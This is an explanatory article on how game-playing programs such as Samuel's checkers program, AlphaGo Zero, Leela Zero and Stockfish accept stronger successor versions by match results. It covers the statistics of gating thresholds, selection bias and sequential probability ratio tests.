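# How game-playing programs accept stronger successors by match results

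## What does it mean to recognise a stronger player?

Programs that learn board games such as checkers, chess and Go improve by small changes, and after each change a person or some part of the program has to decide whether to keep the new version. A common way to decide is to have the old and new versions play a match and keep the new one if it wins often enough. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) used a rule of this sort to accept or reject new versions of its neural network, and Arthur Samuel used a simpler one for checkers at IBM in the 1950s. The rule doesn't require an explanation of the winner's moves, so a stronger version can replace the old one even if nobody, including the programmers, can say why its moves are better.

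### Vinge's principle and Deep Blue

A chess amateur who could predict every move a champion would make could play those moves and do as well as the champion. So anyone who plays worse than the champion must fail to predict some of the champion's moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

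The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves against Kasparov. If they could have, they would have been able to play at that level themselves. But they knew that the program searched for positions that led to a win, so they had reason to expect its moves to produce good results. As such a program becomes more powerful, an observer can be more confident of the final result, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

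The principle has limits. In noughts and crosses, any attentive adult already knows the best play, so no opponent can play better in ways they can't predict. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry also points out that a person with pen and paper could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations and so predict its moves. Arbital's wording does exclude machine aid, but the reader is right that the principle concerns what a player can work out in the time available. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov says Deep Blue could examine 200 million possible moves per second. A person who checked one per second without sleeping would need more than six years to repeat one second of that work, and would then know Deep Blue's move but have little more idea than before of why it was good.

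A weak player can believe that Kasparov is stronger than some lesser grandmaster without being able to tell the two apart by their moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes himself as such a player in *Belief in Intelligence*. If asked to guess either player's next move, he could only name the best move he can find himself, and he would name the same one for both. His belief still has content because it is a prediction about results. He thinks the game is more likely to end in a win for Kasparov than in a draw or a loss, and a few games can show that he is wrong.

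Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any given turn, the observer has the same expectations about both players' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a random blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably means that its search found something the observer missed, so the observer should now expect to do worse. Confidence in a stronger player is thus a belief about how its moves relate to winning, which is not included in a list of move probabilities.

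That confidence can rest on reasoning about how the player works or on the player's record. According to LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers considered how it searched through possible continuations and arrived at a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay relies on the record instead, observing that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but that he has beaten ordinary masters and we can predict that he will again. Reasoning about the search gave the programmers good cause to expect strong play, but they could hardly determine from it whether the play would be strong enough to beat Kasparov, who won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. A record of games is more direct evidence of that, though it doesn't explain how the player wins. Game programs rely on the record, but some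 theorists, including Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, want confidence in programs that rewrite themselves to rest on reasoning about how they work. Fallenstein and Soares's work on reliable reasoning about more intelligent future versions appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

### Producing, recognising and understanding

Three abilities are easily confused. Producing a better player means making a change that makes the program play better. Recognising that it is better means telling that change apart from the many that made no difference or did harm. Understanding why it is better means being able to explain what the new player does differently and why this works. People who follow chess can recognise the stronger of two grandmasters from a table of results, even though they could not produce such a player and often understand little of the games.

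In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby distinguished producing answers from recognising correct ones, and argued that producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of a colliding gas molecule as binary digits, the molecules in each cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and its false variants just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing down the false ones, and Ashby held that intelligence consists of this selectivity.

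He then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select and so can do no more than the designer. He replied that selection can happen in two stages, with a small first choice leading to a much larger one. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve removes the stones. In another of his examples, a man who needs a plumber chooses between the only two he knows, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds the right number among some 50,000 in the directory, a choice of about 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000).

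A match between two versions of a program is a sieve in Ashby's sense. The programmer chooses the rule "keep whichever wins", and the results of the games determine which version is kept, even though both may play far better than the programmer. Ashby's argument shows that such a sieve can exist, but not how finely a particular one sorts or whether it keeps the right versions.

### Games, networks and search

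The games are two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. The University of Washington's *Game Playing* (2017) explains that in a zero-sum game one player's win is the other's loss, though draws are possible. Perfect information means that both players see the whole position, as in chess but not poker. A single result therefore ranks the two players in that game, without any need to weigh different goals against each other.

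Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that every chess position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Nobody has a practical method for determining the class of every position, so programmers compare players with each other in test matches. If they had such a method, they could instead check each of a new player's moves against the correct answer. If the starting position is a draw, as Shannon thought master games suggested, then a win proves that the loser made a mistake, though the winner may have made mistakes too.

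Most strong programs combine looking ahead with judging positions. The older search method, minimax, follows the possible moves to a certain depth, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead samples continuations, concentrating on those that look promising and deliberately leaving others out. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* reports that MCTS worked much better than minimax in Go. In programs of the AlphaGo Zero type, a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, guides this search. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates who will win. Each step of the search adds a visit (also called a simulation) to the moves it passes through, and the program plays the most visited move. The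 number of visits is the usual measure of how much a program searches. Any comparison between programs must take it into account, because each player is a network together with a search, and a weaker network with more visits may beat a stronger one with fewer.

Such a network learns by self-play, in which the program plays games against itself or its earlier versions. The training routine periodically saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. In programs that test checkpoints by matches, the new checkpoint is called the candidate, and the version it has to beat is called the current best. The two play a fixed set of games called the gating match.

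### Samuel's checkers program

The idea of keeping whatever plays better is older than neural networks of this kind. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Alan Turing proposed in his essay "Chess" (1953) that a machine should try out variations in its method of play, such as different piece values, and adopt those that lead to more satisfactory results. A few years later, Samuel had a program running that did something close to this. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that after 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

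Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead by minimax and scored the resulting positions with a formula. The formula was a weighted sum of 16 board features, drawn from a list of 38, plus a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted the weights after each of its moves and replaced features that seemed to contribute little, while Beta used the same formula throughout each game.

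Alpha compared the score it had given a position earlier with the score it obtained by looking ahead from a later one, and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this, because Alpha could judge the changes only by the formula they were supposed to improve. Looking ahead reduced the problem, since even a crude formula is more informative when applied several moves further on. The games against Beta added a different kind of check, based on which program was winning.

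At the end of each game, a neutral part of the program compared the two players. If Alpha had won, or was ahead when the game was cut off, Beta received Alpha's current formula. If Beta had won or was ahead, Alpha kept its formula but received a black mark. After a set number of black marks, usually three, the program treated Alpha as being on the wrong track and set the weight of its leading term to zero. Samuel wanted this drastic change because a formula can reach a point where every small change makes it worse, even though much better formulas exist.

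In the later vocabulary, Alpha is the candidate, Beta is the current best, and the gating match is a single game. Leaving draws aside, an Alpha exactly as strong as Beta would pass half the time. In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It won three of the first seven games, six of the next seven, then five, then only two. The play was extremely poor at the start, but by the last seven games the program was approaching the level of what people called "a better-than-average player". Alpha was losing more often even as the program got stronger, because Beta got a new formula each time Alpha won, which changed the opponent. Samuel expected wins to become rarer as learning went on, because a good formula is harder to improve.

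Samuel also noticed that Beta might adopt a formula after a chance win, or after a game in which Alpha gained an early advantage and its formula then deteriorated. For a second series he therefore required a majority of wins before Beta would change. Alpha now won 18 games, lost four and drew six, and the learning looked much steadier. It is hard to say how much the stricter test contributed, because Samuel had changed the learning procedure in several other ways at the same time, and a programming error had switched off the adoption rule for part of the series.

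Samuel's checkers program stopped unfinished games at 70 moves and judged them on the final position. Games in the first series averaged 68 moves, counting both sides. If the limit counted moves the same way, many results must have come from this judgement and few from finished games. Unlike a win under the rules of checkers, a judgement that one side is ahead is only as reliable as the method used to make it. Samuel also had to set the direction of improvement himself, by fixing the term for pieces so that the program could not alter it. With the sign of that term reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

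The process relied little on understanding throughout. Samuel could not define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, and he had found some of his own features more or less by accident. Success against Beta also did not make the program competent in every position. After 28 games, it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. A later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a new method that Samuel thought much superior to the weighted formula, but even the program that used it could not outplay checkers masters.

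A program can replace itself with a better version based on match results alone. Samuel's program did this with a test that was short, noisy and partly a matter of judgement. Later programs played far more games per decision and reached a far higher level, but the same questions apply to them. When a candidate beats the current best version and replaces it, what has the match established, and what does that conclusion depend on?

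## How did AlphaGo Zero decide whether to accept a new network?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs began by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, given only the rules and a few related facts, such as the symmetry of the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that ran at the same time: one played games, one trained the network on them, and one tested new checkpoints against the current best. The test follows the same principle as Samuel's for checkers, but uses 400 games per decision instead of one.

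### Playing the training games

Only the current best plays training games. In each iteration it plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations of MCTS before every move, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows one line of possible moves. At each position along the line it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers, Q and U. Q is the average value that the network has given to positions reached through that move in earlier simulations. U is a bonus for exploration:

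U = k × P × √(visits to all moves in this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability that the network's policy gives to the move, and k is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. A move with a high P and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as visits accumulate. If the move keeps leading to bad positions, its Q falls and the search tries other moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

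The program then converts the visit counts into search probabilities. If the 1,600 visits are split among three moves as 800, 600 and 200, the moves' probabilities are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random with these probabilities so that the games differ. After that, it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's policy before each search, which gives every legal move some chance of a visit.

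To save time, the program resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below a threshold. DeepMind disabled resignation in one game in ten and used those games to set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5 per cent of the games it resigned.

For every position in these games, the program stores the position, the search probabilities (π) and the result (z), which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

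### Training the network

The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. For each position the network outputs a policy p and a value v, and the training process adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The expression (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner, where v is the prediction, between −1 and 1, and z is 1 if the player to move wins and −1 if that player loses. If v is 0.6, the error is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a defeat, so this term penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

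The cross-entropy, −πᵀ log p, compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search probabilities, π. It is the negative sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. It is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a network that gave each move 0.5 would score 0.69, while one that matched the search would score 0.50.

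The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant, c = 0.0001. It penalizes large weights, which helps keep the network from overfitting to the games in the batch.

The method works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose on its own. A network that learns to imitate the search therefore improves, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. But the program produces most of its own training data. The result z comes from the end of a game, while π comes from a search that relies on the network's own estimates. Samuel had faced a similar difficulty with his scoring formula. A low loss shows that a network predicts recent searches and results well, but a gating match is a direct test of whether a player using that network wins more games.

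### The gating match

After every 1,000 training steps (one batch each), AlphaGo Zero saves a checkpoint, which plays 400 games against the current best network. Both sides run 1,600 simulations per move and always play the most visited move, without the random choices used in the training games, because the aim is to play as strongly as possible. If the candidate wins more than 55 per cent of the games, which means at least 221, it becomes the current best and plays the training games from then on. The margin above one half is meant to prevent a candidate from being accepted by luck.

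The decision depended only on how many games the candidate won. Silver and colleagues show a training game from the seventieth hour that White won by half a point. In a gating match, such a win would count as much as a win by a large margin. The candidate's moves, plans and estimates of who was ahead mattered only through their effect on who won. Nobody reviewed the decisions, since the whole algorithm ran without human intervention, but people had set the number of games, the number of simulations and the 55 per cent threshold in advance.

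The stated purpose of the test was to ensure that the training games were always of the best available quality. The only consequence of failing was that the candidate did not generate those games. Training continued, and the paper describes no step that reset the weights after a failure, so the next candidate was usually much the same network with 1,000 more steps of training. Samuel's program made far more drastic changes after repeated losses. Testing also took relatively little computation. A three-day training run used 700,000 batches and so produced about 700 checkpoints. Testing them all took some 280,000 games, about 6 per cent of the number played for training.

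Even if both players always choose the most visited move, their games can differ because the program randomly rotates or reflects the board in one of eight ways before the network evaluates each new position. The network's output can differ slightly between these orientations, which can change the search and sometimes the move. The paper does not report how varied the 400 games were.

The match tests a network only in combination with its search, which adds greatly to its playing strength. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's final network without search, by having it play its most probable move. Without search, it was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion Fan Hui. With search, it was stronger than every earlier version. Some researchers prefer to compare networks without search, as *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience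 Replay* (2026) does in all its evaluations of a Go program called QZero. A candidate could pass one test and fail the other, for instance if its policy had improved but its values had become worse at guiding a search. A result at 0.4 seconds per move also does not guarantee the same result at two hours per game.

Later programs used the same idea with other settings. The volunteers behind Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, also had new networks play matches against the current best, a process that *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) calls gating. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a more lenient version in KataGo, where a candidate needs only 100 wins in 200 games. These games use 300 search steps per move at first and 400 later, and keep some randomness in the choice of moves. Because of such differences, one program could accept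 a candidate that another would reject.

### What the test could not contribute

A gating match can only reject bad candidates, so the good ones have to come from training. In a question session that two of the researchers held on Reddit, the writer Gwern asked why the training had been so stable, given that programs trained by self-play often forget what they have learned or go round in circles. One reader suggested that the 55 per cent rule helped because it kept out versions weaker than their predecessors. Gwern replied that there must already be steady improvement "for the ratchet to help at all".

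David Silver, who led the research, explained this differently from the reader. He said the search greatly improved both the moves and the results that the network learned from, and that this seemed much more stable than making small adjustments to the policy directly. Thomas Anthony, who had been working on a very similar algorithm, also credited the search. He argued that if a network starts to rely on an opponent's weak reply in some position, the search will tend to find a better reply before the network has learned to aim for that position.

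These explanations come from people who knew the method well, but not from experiments on the gate. The AlphaGo Zero paper compares several network designs but reports no run in which every checkpoint was accepted. The program's success therefore shows that learning can go well with a gate in place, but not whether the gate was necessary.

### Judging by likeness to expert play

DeepMind could instead have judged candidates by how often they chose the same moves as strong human players. A comparison in the paper shows what would have happened. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human players' moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested it and the self-taught networks on GoKifu, a separate collection of professional games.

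| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A block is a group of layers, so a network with 40 blocks is about twice as deep as one with 20. The error is scaled so that rating every position as even would give 0.25.

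The human-trained network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one, and at the start of training it also played better. But within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it. Ranking the networks by how well they predicted professional moves would still have favored the weaker, human-trained network, even over the self-taught network that had trained for 40 days.

Predicting the winner looks like a better criterion, since the self-taught networks did better on it. (One sentence in the authors' manuscript says the opposite, but these figures come from its own table.) It would still not have ranked all three networks correctly. The 40-block network's error was slightly larger than the 20-block network's, by 0.003, so a judge using this number alone would have kept the older network. Yet *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that the program became stronger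 still after 40 days.

A comparison of network designs gave a similar result. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had used separate networks for policy and value. Combining them into a single network made move predictions slightly less accurate but the program considerably stronger.

Likeness to expert play separates good play from random play, and a program still below the experts' level can learn much from them. The measure becomes misleading as a program approaches and passes that level, because improvements on expert play then count as mistakes. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, who was not involved in the research, made a similar point about training in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), saying that with imitation "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans".

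An expert who marked AlphaGo Zero's corner play against the textbooks would have seen it improve and then apparently get worse. Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners, and AlphaGo Zero discovered several of them by itself. After 10 hours of training it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner on the point three lines from each edge. Professionals play this sequence too, but the program later favoured a variation they had not known.

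Professionals already had trouble with earlier versions' moves. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that they had begun trying AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasions in tournaments, although nobody fully understood how some of these tactics led to victory. The players were not yet winning consistently with them, perhaps because they did not know how to follow them up. In a commentary published alongside Singh's *A big step for AI* in Nature, Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association found that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had largely converged on human ones. They called some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". It seemed to gain a little in some places and lose a little in others, yet somehow ended up slightly ahead.

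A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders very early, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training. A likely reason is that its network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, while the outcome of a ladder can depend on a stone in the opposite corner. An examiner who treated ladders as a basic requirement would have failed networks that already handled much harder parts of the game. The gating match would penalise a weakness with ladders only if it made the candidate lose games, which was less likely while the current best network had the same weakness.

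Strong players can also misjudge a program's ability when they have only its moves to go on. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells a story from the first game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, then the best player in the world. One of the program's rook moves puzzled Kasparov and his team, and they concluded that it must have found a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, a bug caused the move. In the second game, Kasparov thought one move was so unlike a computer's that he suspected human intervention, but he later admitted that he had been wrong.

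### The matches against earlier versions

AlphaGo Zero's first full training run lasted about three days and included 4.9 million games against itself. By Silver and colleagues' measurements, it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, they played it against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of that match, with two hours per player plus some extra time. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 spread over many machines.

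The match against AlphaGo Lee tested whether the accepted networks had also improved against other opponents, which the gating matches could not show. In those matches, each candidate had faced only a recent version of itself, at 0.4 seconds per move. AlphaGo Lee came from outside that series, with a different network design, and had been trained on human games. Both sides also had far more time to think. Such a one-sided result would be hard to explain if the accepted networks had only become better at beating each other.

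For a second run, DeepMind started again from random play with the 40-block network. The program played 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. It then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, again with two hours per player. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm and kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it had started from human games and also relied on hand-designed features of the position. This match therefore comes closer than the earlier one to comparing learning with and without human knowledge, although the paper does not state how long Master had trained.

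The paper reports no games between AlphaGo Zero and a human player. The claim that AlphaGo Zero plays better than any person assumes that, because it beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master so heavily, it would also beat the people they beat.

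## How much does winning 55 per cent of 400 games prove?

If two equally strong players play 400 games, and each game is like the toss of a fair coin, they will split the games evenly in only about one match in 25. On average, the luckier player will finish 16 games ahead. AlphaGo Zero's threshold of 221 wins is meant to stop such luck from deciding which network plays the training games. A candidate's chance of passing can be calculated from its true strength.

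### The chance of passing

Let p be the candidate's true win rate, meaning the share of games it would win against the current best in an endless series under the same conditions. If p stays constant and no game affects another, the chance of exactly k wins in 400 games follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(400, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games are the wins. The chance of passing is the sum of P(k) for every k from 221 to 400.

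A normal curve gives a quick check. For equal players, the number of wins has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The cut-off, halfway between 220 and 221 wins, is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.0 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

The last column of the table applies the same method to KataGo's rule of 100 wins in 200 games.

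| Candidate's true win rate | Chance of at least 221 wins in 400 | Chance of at least 100 wins in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 48% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 52.8% |
| 52% | 10.6% | 73.8% |
| 55% | 48.1% | 93.2% |
| 60% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

AlphaGo Zero's rule rejects nearly all candidates that are only equal to the current player, but it also rejects most small improvements. A candidate with a true win rate of 52 per cent fails about nine times in ten. Even one with a true win rate of 55 per cent fails slightly more often than it passes, because it must win more than 220 games, and 220 is its average.

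More games would help, but halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number needed. Telling a candidate that wins 52 per cent of its games from one that wins half, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, takes nearly 6,800 games. In 2018, ez4u argued in *LZ's progression*, a thread on a Go forum, that many Leela Zero candidates that scored below 50 per cent in their 400-game matches would have scored above it over 10,000 games.

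AlphaGo Zero's strict threshold delayed small improvements more than it lost them, because training continued after a rejection and a small improvement had further chances to pass. If seven candidates in a row each had a true win rate of 52 per cent, at least one would have a better than even chance of passing. Small gains could also add up while the current best stayed the same, until the difference was large enough to show in a match.

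Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some candidates pass by luck. If all of the roughly 700 checkpoints in the three-day run had been exactly as strong as the networks they faced, about 14 would still have passed (700 × 0.0202). Replacing a network with an equally strong one doesn't make the training games worse. A candidate with a true win rate of 48 per cent would make them worse, but it passes only about once in 450 matches.

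### Why accepted candidates look better than they are

Those 14 lucky candidates would have won 224 games each on average, or 56 per cent. A record of the matches would show 14 improvements when there had been none. Michel Van den Bergh described this problem in the discussion under Linscott's *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018), which concerned Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. He wrote that if all networks are equally strong, a project that accepts only the winners will seem to make steady progress "whereas in reality you are stagnating". moha, a member of the Go forum, gave the extreme case of a bug that makes every network play at random. A few per cent of the networks would still pass, and the chart of progress would keep rising.

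AlphaGo Zero was clearly not in that position, since it later beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. But the same effect also exaggerates real improvements. A candidate with a true win rate of 52 per cent averages 56.3 per cent in the matches it passes, and one with a true rate of 55 per cent averages 57.1 per cent. These averages are higher than the true rates because they leave out the matches in which the candidate scored too low to pass.

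How far to discount a result depends on how much candidates really differ. Suppose their true win rates are spread around 50 per cent in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s percentage points. A 400-game match adds random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best estimate of a candidate's true win rate is

50 + (measured rate − 50) × s² ÷ (s² + 2.5²)

If s is 2, a measured 56 per cent suggests a true rate of about 52.3 per cent. moha guessed that most Leela Zero networks measured at above 55 per cent were really "around 52% or so", which would be about right for that spread. If candidates differ less than that, the measured rate should overstate the true one by more. By June 2019 the same thread, *LZ's progression* (2019), linked to extensive tests of Leela Zero's recent networks. They put the true gain at about 5 Elo points per accepted network, which corresponds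 to a win rate of only 50.7 per cent. The post gives this figure without the method, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the expected pattern of true gains being smaller than measured ones.

The 2 per cent error rate is the chance that an equal candidate passes. The share of accepted candidates that are merely equal can be much higher. If 600 candidates were equal and 100 had a true win rate of 52 per cent, about 12 of the equal ones and 11 of the better ones would pass, so more than half of the accepted networks would be no improvement.

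Van den Bergh called it "fundamentally wrong" to use the same matches for accepting networks and for measuring progress. The remedy is to measure progress with new games, played after the decision, that had no part in the selection. The website Next Chess Move does this for the chess program Stockfish, playing each development version 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, an old release (*Dev Builds » 20260510-0949*, 2026).

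### When a lenient threshold is better

KataGo's test, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* calls "fairly lightweight", accepts an equally strong candidate 52.8 per cent of the time. This is more than half because a 100–100 tie counts as a pass. The test also accepts nearly a third of candidates with a true win rate of 48 per cent. But a candidate with a true win rate of 40 per cent passes only about three times in a thousand, so the test still protects the training games from a badly damaged network.

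Whether that is too lenient depends on what one expects of a candidate before the match. Van den Bergh noted that the best cut-off depends on how improvements and regressions are distributed, which nobody knows accurately and can change quickly during training. Suppose, for example, that training usually helps a little, so that candidates' true win rates average 50.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The random error in a 200-game match is about 3.5 points, much larger than the real differences between candidates. A candidate that scores 48 per cent is therefore still more likely to be better than the current best than worse, and only a score below about 44 per cent would reverse that.

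The consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting a candidate also matter. Accepting a useless change to a conventional chess program leaves extra code to maintain, while a new checkpoint of the same network takes up no more room than the old one. Van den Bergh thought that a very strict cut-off worked extremely well for programs like Stockfish. He was less sure about a network in training, because a temporary regression may turn into an improvement later, and accepting it may help the network out of a dead end. Rejecting a good candidate means that an older network keeps producing the training games.

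The Leela Chess Zero project accepted candidates that appeared up to 50 Elo points weaker, equivalent to a score of about 43 per cent. A participant called GK objected that the test had just rejected a network measured at −56 points after accepting three at −46, −28 and −18, which added up to −92. Some of those losses were probably noise, but GK was right that lenient thresholds have a weakness. They limit how much strength a program can lose in one step but not over many.

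### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A match can end early without changing the verdict. Once a candidate has lost 180 of its 400 games, it can no longer reach the 221 wins it needs. If the candidate is equal in strength to the current program, stopping then saves only about 40 games. Saving more requires stopping while either verdict is still possible.

Stopping a match early raises the error rate if it is done carelessly. If a programmer checked the score after 200 games and accepted any candidate above 55 per cent, 6.9 per cent of equally strong candidates would pass at that check alone. Extending a match can have a similar effect. In August 2019 a forum member with the username And noticed that a Leela Zero network had passed with 390 wins to 318, although matches normally had 400 games. In a match planned for 708 games, an equally strong network would win at least 390 only about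 0.4 per cent of the time. The chance would be higher if the project had kept playing until the score cleared 55 per cent, but the score doesn't show whether it did.

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) solves this by fixing the error rates in advance and leaving the number of games open. ChessBio's *SPRT* credits it to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The tester chooses two win rates, p₀ for a candidate not worth accepting and p₁ for one that is. After w wins and l losses, the log-likelihood ratio is

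LLR = w × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + l × ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are if the true rate is p₁ than if it is p₀. The test accepts the candidate when the LLR reaches ln((1 − β) ÷ α) and rejects it when the LLR falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α)). Here α is the permitted chance of accepting a candidate at p₀, and β is the permitted chance of rejecting one at p₁. With both at 0.05, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, so play stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

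With p₀ at 50 per cent and p₁ at 55 per cent, each win adds 0.095 to the log-likelihood ratio and each loss subtracts 0.105. A candidate that won its first 31 games would pass without playing any more. By Wald's approximations, a match lasts about 530 games on average if the true win rate is 50 or 55 per cent, and about 860 if it is 52.5 per cent. A fixed-length match with the same error rates would need about 1,080 games.

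AlphaGo Zero's match was shorter because its rules allowed far more good candidates to be rejected. It had a 2 per cent chance of accepting an equal candidate and a 52 per cent chance of rejecting one that would win 55 per cent of games in the long run. An SPRT with the same error rates would need only about 110 games on average to decide on the equal candidate and 240 to decide on the better one. DeepMind had little reason to save those games, since there were so few test games compared with training games.

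West, Maire and colleagues (2019) used a different stopping rule in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, for a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. It played Racing Kings, a chess variant in which players race their kings across the board. During each match between a challenger and the current best program, they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the challenger's win rate, using Wilson's formula with a correction for whole numbers of games. The challenger replaced the current best if the whole interval lay above 50 per cent. The current best stayed if the whole interval lay below 50 per cent, or if it shrank to less than 10 percentage points without a decision. In an even match without draws, the interval gets that narrow after about 400 games.

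A 95 per cent interval is 95 per cent reliable when it is calculated once, at a point chosen beforehand. Checking it repeatedly gives an equal challenger many chances to pass by luck. If the checks start with the first game, six straight wins are enough to pass. An equal challenger wins its first six games in one match out of 64, and it can also pass later in the other matches. West and colleagues acknowledged that the rule does not provide exactly 95 per cent confidence, but considered it precise enough for choosing which network should generate training games. That is reasonable where a wrong choice does little harm and the next match can correct it.

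### Stockfish's public testing system

Stockfish's developers look for gains much smaller than 5 percentage points. They use Fishtest, a public testing system that runs the games on volunteers' computers. Because chess has many draws, a hypothesis about the average score does not fix the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system therefore uses a generalised SPRT, which estimates the unknown probabilities by choosing the values that best fit the games so far. Fishtest states p₀ and p₁ in normalised Elo, which measures a player's advantage relative to the random spread of the results. This makes the expected length of a test depend only on the two bounds, whatever the share of draws.

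According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change must pass two tests, the first in games with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the second in games with 60 seconds plus 0.6. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the bounds as 0 and 2 points for the short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long ones. In a game without draws, 2 points would mean a win rate of about 50.3 per cent.

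A change to Stockfish's parameters in May 2026 shows how many games such precision requires. Next Chess Move reproduces the record of its tests, which used even longer games. With bounds of 0 and 2, the new version passed after 78,172 games, winning 20,207, losing 19,894 and drawing 38,071, which gave it 50.2 per cent of the points. It then passed with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 after another 44,360 games. An improvement of this size would almost always have failed AlphaGo Zero's match.

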